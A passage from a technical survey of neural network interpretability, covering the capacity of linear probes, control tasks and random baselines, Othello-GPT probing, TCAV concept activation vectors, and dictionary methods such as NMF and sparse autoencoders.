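are linearly separable. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the version for hyperplanes through the origin. A probe's constant $b$ acts as one extra dimension, which gives the formula above.

The proof adds one point at a time. If some hyperplane that separates the old points can pass through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point costs one dimension, and therefore

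$$C(p+1,n)=C(p,n)+C(p,n-1).$$

In a plane, the formula gives these numbers:

| Points | Possible labellings | Separable by a line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 22 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 |

When the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that a line cannot separate are the "exactly one" labelling from the earlier example and its reverse. In general, every labelling is separable when $p\le n+1$, and half of them are separable when $p=2(n+1)$. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, concluded that a linear classifier has a natural capacity of two examples per adjustable weight, and credited the counting formula to several earlier authors.

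In a large layer, the share of random labellings that a linear probe can fit falls abruptly as the number of sentences grows. BERT's final layer has 768 units, so a probe on it can fit any labelling of 769 sentences whose activations are in general position. It can still fit more than 99.9% of random labellings of 1,400 sentences, but fewer than 0.01% of those of 1,700.

The obvious remedy is to test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on. Cover's report also shows why this works. It calls a new point ambiguous if hyperplanes that fit the training examples can put it on either side. With four random points in a plane and a random separable labelling, a fifth point is ambiguous with probability $8/14$, or 57%. In high dimensions the probability stays close to 1 until there are more than about two examples per dimension. A perfect fit to arbitrary labels thus leaves the labels of most new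 examples undetermined, so accuracy on them should fall to chance.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses probes to distinguish three "evidence states" in 13 language models, with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91. As a check, the paper also trains probes on shuffled labels. Their accuracy averages 0.332, about the same as guessing among three classes. The original scores must therefore come from a real relation between activations and labels. It remains open whether the network learned that relation and whether the relation concerns the intended concept. For example, if most of the striped things in the examples are zebras standing on grass, a probe for "striped" may do well by detecting grass.

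### Untrained networks

The MNIST experiment had already shown that random weights can make a layer easier to read. A probe on a trained network may therefore be accurate because of the input and the network's design rather than anything the network learned. Researchers can check this by training the same probe on a network with the same design but random weights.

Probing an untrained copy of a network can show that a result doesn't depend on training. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) used linear probes to read eleven chemical properties from the activations of a network that assembles molecules step by step. Probes on an untrained copy did essentially as well on every property. For drug-likeness, which training had rewarded, the two scores were within 0.005 of each other. The researchers conclude that the probes were picking up how the network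 receives and combines descriptions of atoms. Shuffling the labels can't detect this problem, because the relation between activations and labels is real.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found "significant" responses. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT with random weights. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe could tell positive from negative better than chance. The paper recommends running the same analysis on, say, 100 randomised copies of a network and counting how many match the trained one. In its probing experiments, this comparison eliminated some findings and made others considerably smaller.

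### Control tasks

Testing on held-out examples has another weakness in language, because the same words recur in new sentences. A probe trained to label parts of speech could identify each word and look up its usual label. To measure how well a probe can do this way, Hewitt and Liang designed *control tasks*. In these tasks, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, drawn from the same 45 parts of speech, and keeps it wherever the word appears. "Run" might always count as an adjective. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

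Hewitt and Liang probed both ELMo, a 2018 language model with two main layers, and an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The non-linear probe in the table has one hidden layer.

| Activations | Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | non-linear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
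| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it also memorised arbitrary labels almost perfectly, so we can infer very little about ELMo from the gain. Even the linear probe memorised more than two thirds of the arbitrary labels. Making the probes smaller increased selectivity, and a constrained linear probe reached 33.0 while still getting 97.0% of the parts of speech right. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes, didn't reliably increase selectivity.

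The last two rows complicate the comparison with untrained networks. The probe on ELMo's second layer predicts parts of speech about as accurately as the probe on the untrained network, but it had less opportunity to rely on word identity, because words are harder to identify from that layer. This suggests that the layer represents something more general than word identity. Hewitt and Liang therefore reject the comparison of probes to thermometers and liken them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials.

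Selectivity also has a problem, since a probe can memorise a word's label only if the activations reveal which word it is. A high score on a control task may therefore reflect the layer as much as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that prompts the language model itself instead of attaching a classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise labels then scores badly even if it ends up accurate, because memorising takes extra bits.

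### A board game and the choice of concept

None of these controls tests the labels themselves. A network trained on the board game Othello shows how much the results depend on them. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played, not the board or the rules, and learned to continue games with a legal move 99.99% of the time.

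Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer, which was only slightly better than the 26.7% to 28.9% on a randomised network. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, while its error on the randomised network stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

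Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model and changed the labels. Instead of black and white, their probes had to tell the discs of the player whose turn it is ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). Their accuracies were:

| Labels | Probe | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | linear | 62.2% | 75.0% |
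| Black, white, empty | non-linear | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | linear | 90.9% | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found nearly the same rise for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

The relation between the two sets of labels explains the gap. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and let $t$ be 1 if it is black's turn. The disc is black if $m$ and $t$ are equal and white if they differ. Black discs are at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and white ones at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so no line can separate them, as in the earlier example. If the model has one direction for $m$ and another for $t$, a linear probe can read off whose disc it is but not its colour, while a probe with one hidden layer can work out the colour too. The scores fit this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every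 empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%, close to the 75.0% in the table.

The two papers report different baselines, however. Linear probes on a randomised network reached 71% to 73% accuracy in the first paper but only 34% to 37% in the second. The lower figures are worse than always answering "empty", so those probes were probably a poor fit. The 99.6% accuracy for "mine" and "yours" is far above either baseline, but for black and white, training seems to have added much only when compared with the lower one.

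Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The rules are the same for both players, so a model that only has to find legal moves can do without colours, even though black and white seem the natural way to describe the board. They also imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit whose activation is the square of a distance. The unit could be called a non-linear representation of distance, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and set of test data.

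This makes the strong form of the hypothesis harder to refute. The Othello board looked like a counterexample until a change of labels removed it. Someone could try the same with any failed probe, and if every redefinition were acceptable, the hypothesis would be true of anything a linear classifier can read. A new definition therefore needs evidence beyond the probe's score. Nanda and colleagues had two pieces of such evidence. Some parts of the model take in only every second move, and so only one player's moves, and pushing the activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions changed which moves the model predicted.

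## Concept activation vectors and sensitivity tests

Training a linear probe produces a hyperplane, but Alain and Bengio reported only how accurately it divides the examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) use the hyperplane's normal vector as a direction that represents a concept. They call this vector a *concept activation vector* (CAV) and measure how a network's output changes with a small step along it. They named the procedure *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV) and released a first version in 2017.

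At the time, image classifiers' decisions were commonly explained with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. Each map covers only one image and shows the importance of pixels rather than concepts. Kim and colleagues wanted to answer questions like "how much do stripes matter to the class zebra?" for people with no training in machine learning, and without retraining the network. They describe an interpretation as a function from the network's activation space to a space of human concepts. When that function is linear, they call this *linear interpretability*, which their method assumes from the start.

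### From example pictures to a score

The user begins with a set of pictures that show the concept, such as pictures of striped objects for the concept "striped", and a set of random pictures. The concept doesn't have to be among the network's training labels. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations $h(x)$ at one layer. For a convolutional layer, $h(x)$ is one long list of the activations at all positions and in all channels.

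A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of activations. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original code uses a linear support vector machine by default, which finds a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. The CAV $v$ is the boundary's normal vector, scaled to length one and pointing towards the concept examples.

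Next comes the network's response. Let $g_k$ be the part of the network between this layer and the raw score for class $k$, before the softmax. (Kim and colleagues write $h_{l,k}$ for this function.) The *conceptual sensitivity* of class $k$ for an input $x$ is the directional derivative

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{g_k(h(x)+\epsilon v)-g_k(h(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla g_k(h(x))\cdot v.$$

The gradient $\nabla g_k$ gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. Its dot product with $v$ is the score's rate of change along the CAV. Saliency maps also use derivatives, but with respect to single pixels.

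Finally, the TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures $X_k$ that have a positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

Take the stripe direction from the cup example, $v=(0.6,0.8)$, and four pictures of zebras with different gradients:

| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(2,-1)$ | $1.2-0.8=0.4$ | yes |
| 2 | $(1,1)$ | $0.6+0.8=1.4$ | yes |
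| 3 | $(-2,1)$ | $-1.2+0.8=-0.4$ | no |
| 4 | $(0,3)$ | $0+2.4=2.4$ | yes |

Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. This means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for three quarters of these zebras.

### What the signs leave out

The score of 0.75 reflects only the signs of the sensitivities, so it doesn't mean that stripes account for 75% of the decision, or that they matter more than a concept with a score of 0.6. The average sensitivity in the table is 0.95. Sensitivities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −5 would also give a score of 0.75, although their average of −1.24 suggests that stripes count against the class. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use a measure that accounts for size. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, does this by using the raw derivative.

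Counting signs causes the most trouble when a concept has no effect. In the cup example, the unit with weights $(4,-3)$ did not respond to stripes. Its gradient is $(4,-3)$ for every picture, so its sensitivity along $(0.6,0.8)$ is zero. If the estimated CAV is slightly wrong, however, the score can be 1 or 0. With $v=(0.61,0.79)$ every sensitivity is 0.07 and the score is 1, while with $v=(0.59,0.81)$ every sensitivity is −0.07 and the score is 0. Both vectors are within one degree of the correct one. More examples make the vector more precise, but Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that when a concept's true influence is zero, the sign is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

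The formula also depends on the choice of coordinates. In the earlier rescaling, which doubles the first unit's activation without changing what the network computes, the normal vector becomes $(0.3,0.8)$. Picture 1's gradient becomes $(1,-1)$, so its sensitivity changes from 0.4 to −0.5. Picture 3's sensitivity changes from −0.4 to 0.5, and the two sign changes cancel, leaving the overall score at 0.75. A difference vector would have become $(1.2,0.8)$, and picture 1 would have kept its sensitivity of 0.4. When a classifier is trained on real activations, noise can also pull its normal vector away from the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) concludes that such CAVs may produce arbitrary TCAV scores.

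### Testing against random sets

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues found that random CAVs often have high scores too. They explain that a random direction usually has a small projection onto directions that matter for the class. In one early test, a lace-like texture seemed important for classifying zebras until they compared it with random concepts.

They address this by training the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept pictures but a different random set each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5 by more than the spread of the scores can explain. The published procedure also includes a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, here two. A concept counts as related to the class only if it passes this test.

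For random concepts, where both sets are random, swapping the sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of $s$ into $1-s$ (unless some sensitivities are exactly zero). The average score over many random pairs must therefore be 0.5.

But the 500 runs all share the same concept pictures, which makes the test much easier to pass than it looks. Suppose someone picks 50 random photos, calls them a concept, and compares them with a new set of 50 random photos in each run. For simplicity, assume that the CAV is the difference between the two sets' average activations and that every picture of the class has the same gradient. Each set can then be summarised by its average projection onto the gradient. A run scores 1 if the "concept" set has the higher average projection and 0 if the new random set does.

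Since the "concept" set is itself random, the share of other sets it beats is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. With 500 runs and a threshold of 0.025, the test rejects 0.5 unless that share is between about 45% and 55%, so a meaningless concept passes about nine times out of ten. The actual rate may be lower because real gradients vary from picture to picture. Adding runs makes the problem worse, because it narrows the range in which a meaningless concept fails the test.

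Passing the test does show that the result doesn't depend on one particular random set. To show that the concept matters, we would need to compare its average score with the averages of many random "concepts", each kept fixed across its own runs. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors, which has the same weakness if every random vector comes from a new pair of sets. Users may also do far fewer runs than Kim and colleagues recommend. The sample command provided with their code sets the number of random experiments to 2.

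### Relative CAVs

A CAV depends on the negative examples as much as on the positive ones. For a *relative CAV*, the negative set contains examples of related concepts instead of random pictures. The negative set for brown hair can be pictures of black hair, and the set for "striped" can combine dotted and meshed pictures. The CAVs of related concepts often point in similar directions, and comparing the concepts with each other brings out what distinguishes them.

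Projecting a picture's activations onto a relative CAV measures which of the two concepts the picture resembles more. When Kim and colleagues sorted photos of corgis by their similarity to a relative CAV for stripes, the top photos contained striped objects, such as window blinds. The bottom ones tended to contain checkered or knitted patterns, probably because the negative examples were checkered and knitted. A low score on this CAV therefore doesn't mean that a picture is plain. If a concept had one consistent direction, as defined by counterfactual pairs, the choice of negative examples wouldn't affect it.

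### What the earlier papers contributed

Kim and colleagues justify using directions for concept-based explanation by writing that the approach "is supported by recent work using local linearity". They cite earlier findings about networks from Szegedy and colleagues, Alain and Bengio, *Network Dissection* by Bau and colleagues, and *SVCCA*.

TCAV assumes linearity in two places, only one of which is local. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explain that taking the gradient replaces the later part of the network with a linear approximation around each input's activations. This assumption is modest, since any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough step. The CAV requires a much stronger assumption, that the same vector $v$ represents the concept for every input, and local linearity doesn't establish this. *Robust Semantic Interpretability*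 (2021) describes TCAV as approximating both the early and the later layers linearly. The paper's own method keeps the CAV but replaces the derivative with a step of finite size, to allow for non-linear later layers.

The cited papers give only partial support for that second assumption. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images with the highest activations along a random direction were coherent as a group, but they didn't start with a concept and look for its direction. Their adversarial examples also show that a network's behaviour near an input can be less regular than "linearity" suggests. Alain and Bengio showed that the network's own classes become easier to separate linearly in later layers. Their result doesn't settle whether other concepts are linearly separable, or whether the normal vector of a separating boundary is the direction in which a concept varies.

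Kim and colleagues say that two earlier papers, one by Alain and Bengio and one by Bau and colleagues, show that simple linear classifiers can learn meaningful directions. This is a poor description of the second paper, *Network Dissection*, because its method scores existing units against labelled concepts without training anything. The paper does use one linear classifier, but only to compare how useful different networks' features are for recognising 40 kinds of human action. Its rotation test is evidence that directions are not all alike, but it doesn't show how to find the right direction for a concept.

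The fourth paper comes closest to showing that a network uses directions spread over many units. For Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, a unit is the list of its activations over a whole dataset, and a layer is the space that these lists span. They compare two layers in two steps. First, a singular value decomposition finds the directions in which each layer varies most and keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. Then canonical correlation analysis looks for a direction $a$ in one layer and a direction $b$ in the other whose values are as strongly correlated as possible,

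$$\max_{a,b}\frac{a^{\top}\Sigma_{XY}b}{\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}a}\,\sqrt{b^{\top}\Sigma_{YY}b}},$$

followed by further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ contain the covariances within each layer, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ those between the layers.

Raghu and colleagues trained two copies of a convolutional network from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They matched directions between the copies, then kept only some of those directions in a layer of 512 units. With the first 25 directions and no retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with the whole layer. When they instead kept random units or the most active ones, the network needed many more units to do as well. Even 100 units could not preserve the accuracy that the first 20 directions gave, which suggests that each direction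 is spread across at least five units on average.

This is evidence that the network makes causal use of the 25-dimensional space as a whole, since the rest of the network works with what the 25 directions carry. Any other 25 independent directions in that space would preserve the same information, so the accuracy is not evidence for any individual direction. The directions also have no names, because the method finds them by matching two networks and uses no concept labels. Raghu and colleagues did compare layers with the outputs for five ImageNet classes and found that sensitivity to fire trucks emerges earlier than sensitivity to four dog breeds, but these were again classes that the network had learned to predict.

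Kim and colleagues also cite the work on word vectors, which involves named relations. However, that work uses differences between vectors rather than normals to a classifier's decision boundary, and it tests analogies rather than effects on a prediction. None of these papers fits a direction to a concept outside the network's training labels and then shows that the output depends on it, so that evidence must come from the experiments on TCAV itself.

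### Tests on image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception v3, two ImageNet classifiers. Many results match common sense. Stripes matter for classifying zebras, red for fire engines, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Arms matter for dumbbells, even though the researchers had collected only 30 pictures of arms. This agrees with an earlier observation that images generated to activate the dumbbell class tend to include an arm holding the weight.

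Some of the results point to biases in the data. The concept "female" was relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for one ethnic group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", though the labels included neither gender nor ethnicity. The first version of the method added the whole CAV to the activations and counted how often the class became more probable. In those tests, "red" was important for cucumbers and "baby" for school buses. Kim and colleagues trace these two results to training pictures that show cucumbers next to tomatoes and carrots, and young children in or in front of buses.

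Such findings are useful leads, but they don't establish which property of the concept pictures has the effect. Kim and colleagues generated images that strongly excite the CAVs of several concepts. The knitted textures and corgi faces were easy to recognise, but the "zebra" images also contained textures like water, trees and grass. They conclude that the network associates these backgrounds with zebras. The backgrounds may also come from the example set, like the grass that could mislead a probe for "striped". A positive sensitivity along the "female" CAV could likewise come partly from clothing or the settings of the photographs.

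The accuracy of the linear classifiers roughly indicates where in the network a concept becomes readable. On held-out pictures, accuracy was high in every layer for colours, and rose in later layers for more abstract concepts such as objects and people. Kim and colleagues take this as confirmation that early layers detect simple features and later ones combine them. The results are stronger evidence of separability for objects and people than for colours. The colour examples were artificial pictures with random values in one colour channel and nothing in the others, so a linear classifier could tell red from green in the raw pixels, without any network.

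The TCAV scores also differed between layers. Stripes influenced the zebra class in fairly early layers, while the ethnic concept had a stronger effect on "ping-pong ball" near the output.

### Captions as an approximate ground truth

The zebra example is a weak test of an explanation method because people already expect stripes to matter. Mucsányi and colleagues warn against this confirmation bias in explanation research generally, because an explanation that matches human expectations doesn't show that the model relied on the expected features. To avoid this problem, Kim and colleagues built a test case in which they could independently check what the network was using.

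The researchers took pictures from three classes, zebra, cab and cucumber, and wrote a caption into each one. A noise level $p$ set the chance that a random word replaced the correct caption. With $p=0$, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" written on it, so a network could learn to classify by reading the caption, by looking at the object, or both. The researchers trained four networks on different versions of the data and then tested them on pictures without captions. A network that relied on the object should still do well, and one that relied on the caption should fail.

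The TCAV test used an "image" concept made from ordinary pictures of each class and a "caption" concept made from captioned pictures in which all the pixels outside the caption were shuffled. The TCAV scores closely followed the accuracy on uncaptioned pictures for both cabs and cucumbers. For cabs, the image concept mattered more than the caption in all four networks, even when the captions were reliable.

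This is the paper's best evidence that sensitivity along a CAV reflects what a network uses, and it is stronger than the zebra result because the researchers didn't choose the right answer by intuition. The ground truth is only approximate, though. High accuracy without captions shows that the object is enough to classify a picture, but a network may still use the caption when there is one. The two concepts are also about as different as possible and occupy different parts of the picture, so this result doesn't show that TCAV can separate concepts that usually occur together, such as stripes and savannah grass.

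The researchers used the same networks to test saliency maps on 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person completed six tasks about a single network, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption on ten-point scales, and said how confident they were. The test included only networks trained on captions that were always right or always random.

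People identified the more important concept in 52% of 300 judgements. Guessing would give 50%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led them to the correct answer, the other didn't.

The study shows that participants couldn't reliably tell from these maps whether the object or the caption mattered more to the network. But it doesn't compare the maps with TCAV on equal terms, because participants had to interpret the maps, while the researchers compared the TCAV scores directly with the networks' accuracy. A map could be faithful to the gradient and still be hard for people to interpret.

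### Eye disease and adversarial zebras

The medical test used a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness. The grades ran from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors assign these grades by looking for particular signs, so Kim and colleagues built CAVs for those signs and discussed the results with a medical expert.

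For grade 4, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with this stage, such as scars from laser treatment, and low for other signs. For grade 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors treat as a sign of a higher grade. It often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, which fits this result. The expert said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

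The grade 4 result has the same limitation as the zebra result, because agreement with doctors shows that the scores match how the network should reason, not how it does. The grade 1 result is more persuasive because the scores departed from medical practice in a way that matched the network's actual errors. Still, the researchers didn't test whether changing the network's response to aneurysms would remove those errors, so the explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

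In an appendix, Kim and colleagues examine adversarial examples, the other discovery of Szegedy and colleagues. They computed concept scores for two types of altered image that a network classifies as zebras. The distribution of the scores differed from that for real zebras, which suggests that the network can reach the same label in a different way. They present this as a possible way of detecting attacks, but the demonstration was small, and they reported no detection rate or count of false alarms. They also did not test it against an attacker who designs images to match both the label and the concept scores of real zebras.

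## Concept-based explanation methods after 2018

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. Some later methods search a layer's activations for concepts instead, and others build the concepts into the network from the start. Nearly all of them associate each concept with a vector in activation space, though the vector's meaning is not the same in all of them.

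Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, still relied on labels, but they reversed Szegedy and colleagues' search by starting from a named concept and looking for the vector that best retrieved its images. For each image of the concept, they recorded which units were active and scaled this pattern to length one, then averaged the patterns across images. They assumed one vector per concept because most images of a concept fell into a single cluster. In VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, the vectors for textures and materials retrieved suitable pictures, but those for colours did not.

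Keeping only the units with high values in a class's vector and setting the others to zero raised the probability of the correct class by 0.19 on average. Doing the same with a shuffled vector had almost no effect. The network therefore relies on these units as a group. But this is weak evidence that it uses the direction itself, because the test switched units off instead of moving the activations along the vector.

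### Clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts without concept labels. ACE takes about 50 pictures of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, object parts and whole objects. It resizes every segment to the network's input size and records the segment's activations in a late layer of Inception v3. It then groups nearby segments with k-means and drops segments far from their cluster's centre. ACE treats each remaining cluster as a concept and scores it with TCAV, using the segments as example pictures.

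The clusters make sense to people. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled ones. When asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the same word or a synonym. The concepts also affect the network's predictions. Removing the five most important ones from the pictures made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had got right. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers checked contained a jersey.

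However, these tests concern image regions, and they could give equally good results if the network represented each concept as a compact cluster of activations with no associated direction. ACE assumes only that similar segments have nearby activations. TCAV adds the assumption of linearity when it fits a hyperplane. *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a 2022 review, treats the cluster centres as concept vectors, which makes a concept a point rather than a direction, so doubling the centre of a "striped" cluster needn't give a vector that represents something more striped. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also distinguishes methods that treat concepts as points from methods that treat them as directions.

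### One equation, several answers

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that k-means and its main rivals all solve versions of one problem. Let each row of a matrix $A$ hold the activations for one input. The methods look for a *dictionary* of $k$ vectors, the columns of $V$, and a matrix of coefficients $U$ such that

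$$A\approx UV^{\top},\qquad\text{or, for each input,}\qquad h(x)\approx u_1v_1+\dots+u_kv_k.$$

They choose $U$ and $V$ to minimise the squared error, and each method adds its own constraints. These constraints can matter more than the data. Suppose that a striped cloth gives the activations $(3,1)$, a plain cup gives $(1,3)$, and a striped cup gives their sum, $(4,4)$. Three allowed vectors in the last row, and two in the others, give these results:

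| Method | Constraint | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | one coefficient per input, equal to 1 | $(2,2)$ and $(4,4)$ |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | perpendicular vectors, the first capturing as much as possible | $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$ |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative numbers | $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, or $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, among others |
| Sparse coding | few non-zero coefficients, none negative | $(3,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(4,4)$ |

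Only $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ correspond to stripes and cups. K-means puts the cloth and the plain cup in one cluster and returns two vectors that point the same way. PCA returns a mixture of the concepts and a contrast between them. NMF can find the right pair, but the two axes also reproduce the data exactly. With only two vectors, sparse coding would select the right pair, because that pair needs four non-zero coefficients and the axes need six. With a third vector, it gives the striped cup its own direction and needs only three coefficients.

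ICE and CRAFT, two methods for explaining image classifiers, use NMF. As Fel and colleagues describe them, ICE factorises the activations at each image position, so it can show where a concept appears. CRAFT first averages the activations over positions and rates a concept's importance with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from that concept's coefficient. Both methods assume that concepts only add to the activations and never cancel one another. This suits layers that follow a ReLU, whose activations can't be negative.

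A method can reconstruct a network's activations more accurately than others and still find less stable directions. On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues found that PCA had the lowest reconstruction error, at 0.54, compared with 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But PCA's directions also changed the most when they refitted the methods on different subsets of the images, with an instability score of 0.38, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means.

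More data can't always settle which dictionary is right. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat the concepts as hidden causes of the activations and ask when the activations determine them. In one of their examples, the concept strengths $c$ follow independent normal distributions and $h=Gc$, so the activations are normally distributed with covariance $GG^{\top}$. Now rotate the dictionary by any $Q$. The covariance becomes

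$$GQ(GQ)^{\top}=GQQ^{\top}G^{\top}=GG^{\top}.$$

Both dictionaries predict exactly the same activations but assign different concepts to them. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as that few concepts are present at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* makes that assumption and uses a small network to compute the coefficients. Given a layer's activations $h$, it computes

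$$z=\max(0,\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=Vz+b',$$

and trains on

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, while the second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary usually has many more vectors than the layer has units, to allow for superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that the learned directions scored higher than several baselines on an automated interpretability test, especially in early layers. Researchers have since applied the method to much larger language models and to image networks, and have used the directions to steer models.

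The reconstruction is linear in $z$, but $z$ is not a linear function of $h$. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that NMF and k-means share this property, while PCA does not, and suggests that it may be essential for finding good concepts. The formula for $\hat h$ gives each feature a fixed direction. The step from $h$ to $z$ also restricts each feature to being active on only one side of a hyperplane, so a feature can fire for one concept and nothing else only if that concept is linearly separable from everything else.

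Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, tested whether sparse autoencoders can detect concepts that aren't linearly separable. They placed clusters of points in a plane, some far from the origin, where a line could separate them from the rest, and others closer in, where no line could. In the standard autoencoder, one feature matched an outer cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1 (the score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms), but no feature scored above 0.5 for an inner cluster. A variant that keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients has more flexible boundaries, but it uses the same number of features for every input and so handles concepts of differing complexity badly. The researchers also built an autoencoder that activates features according to the input's distance from learned reference points, and it scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. They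 conclude that the standard method can miss a concept that has its own direction if the concept isn't linearly separable.

### What a successful decomposition can show

These methods return vectors regardless of the data's structure. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) defines the linear representation hypothesis as the existence of a dictionary and coefficients that reproduce the activations, under conditions such as sparsity, and a sparse autoencoder is a tool for computing those coefficients. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) likewise presents the search for directions as a step that follows if the hypothesis holds. A list of interpretable directions is therefore not in itself independent evidence for linearity. Neither is a low reconstruction error, because a dictionary with one vector per input can reproduce any data using a single active coefficient for each input.

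A dictionary of limited size could count as evidence of sparse linear structure if it describes the activations more compactly than it would if they lacked that structure. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), sparse autoencoders meet this standard because they compress activations better than PCA or random control dictionaries with matching statistics do. The paper calls this strong evidence that sparse linear directions are a good statistical fit, but notes that it doesn't guarantee that the directions are interpretable.

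A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that produced them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, so the linear representation hypothesis was true by construction. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

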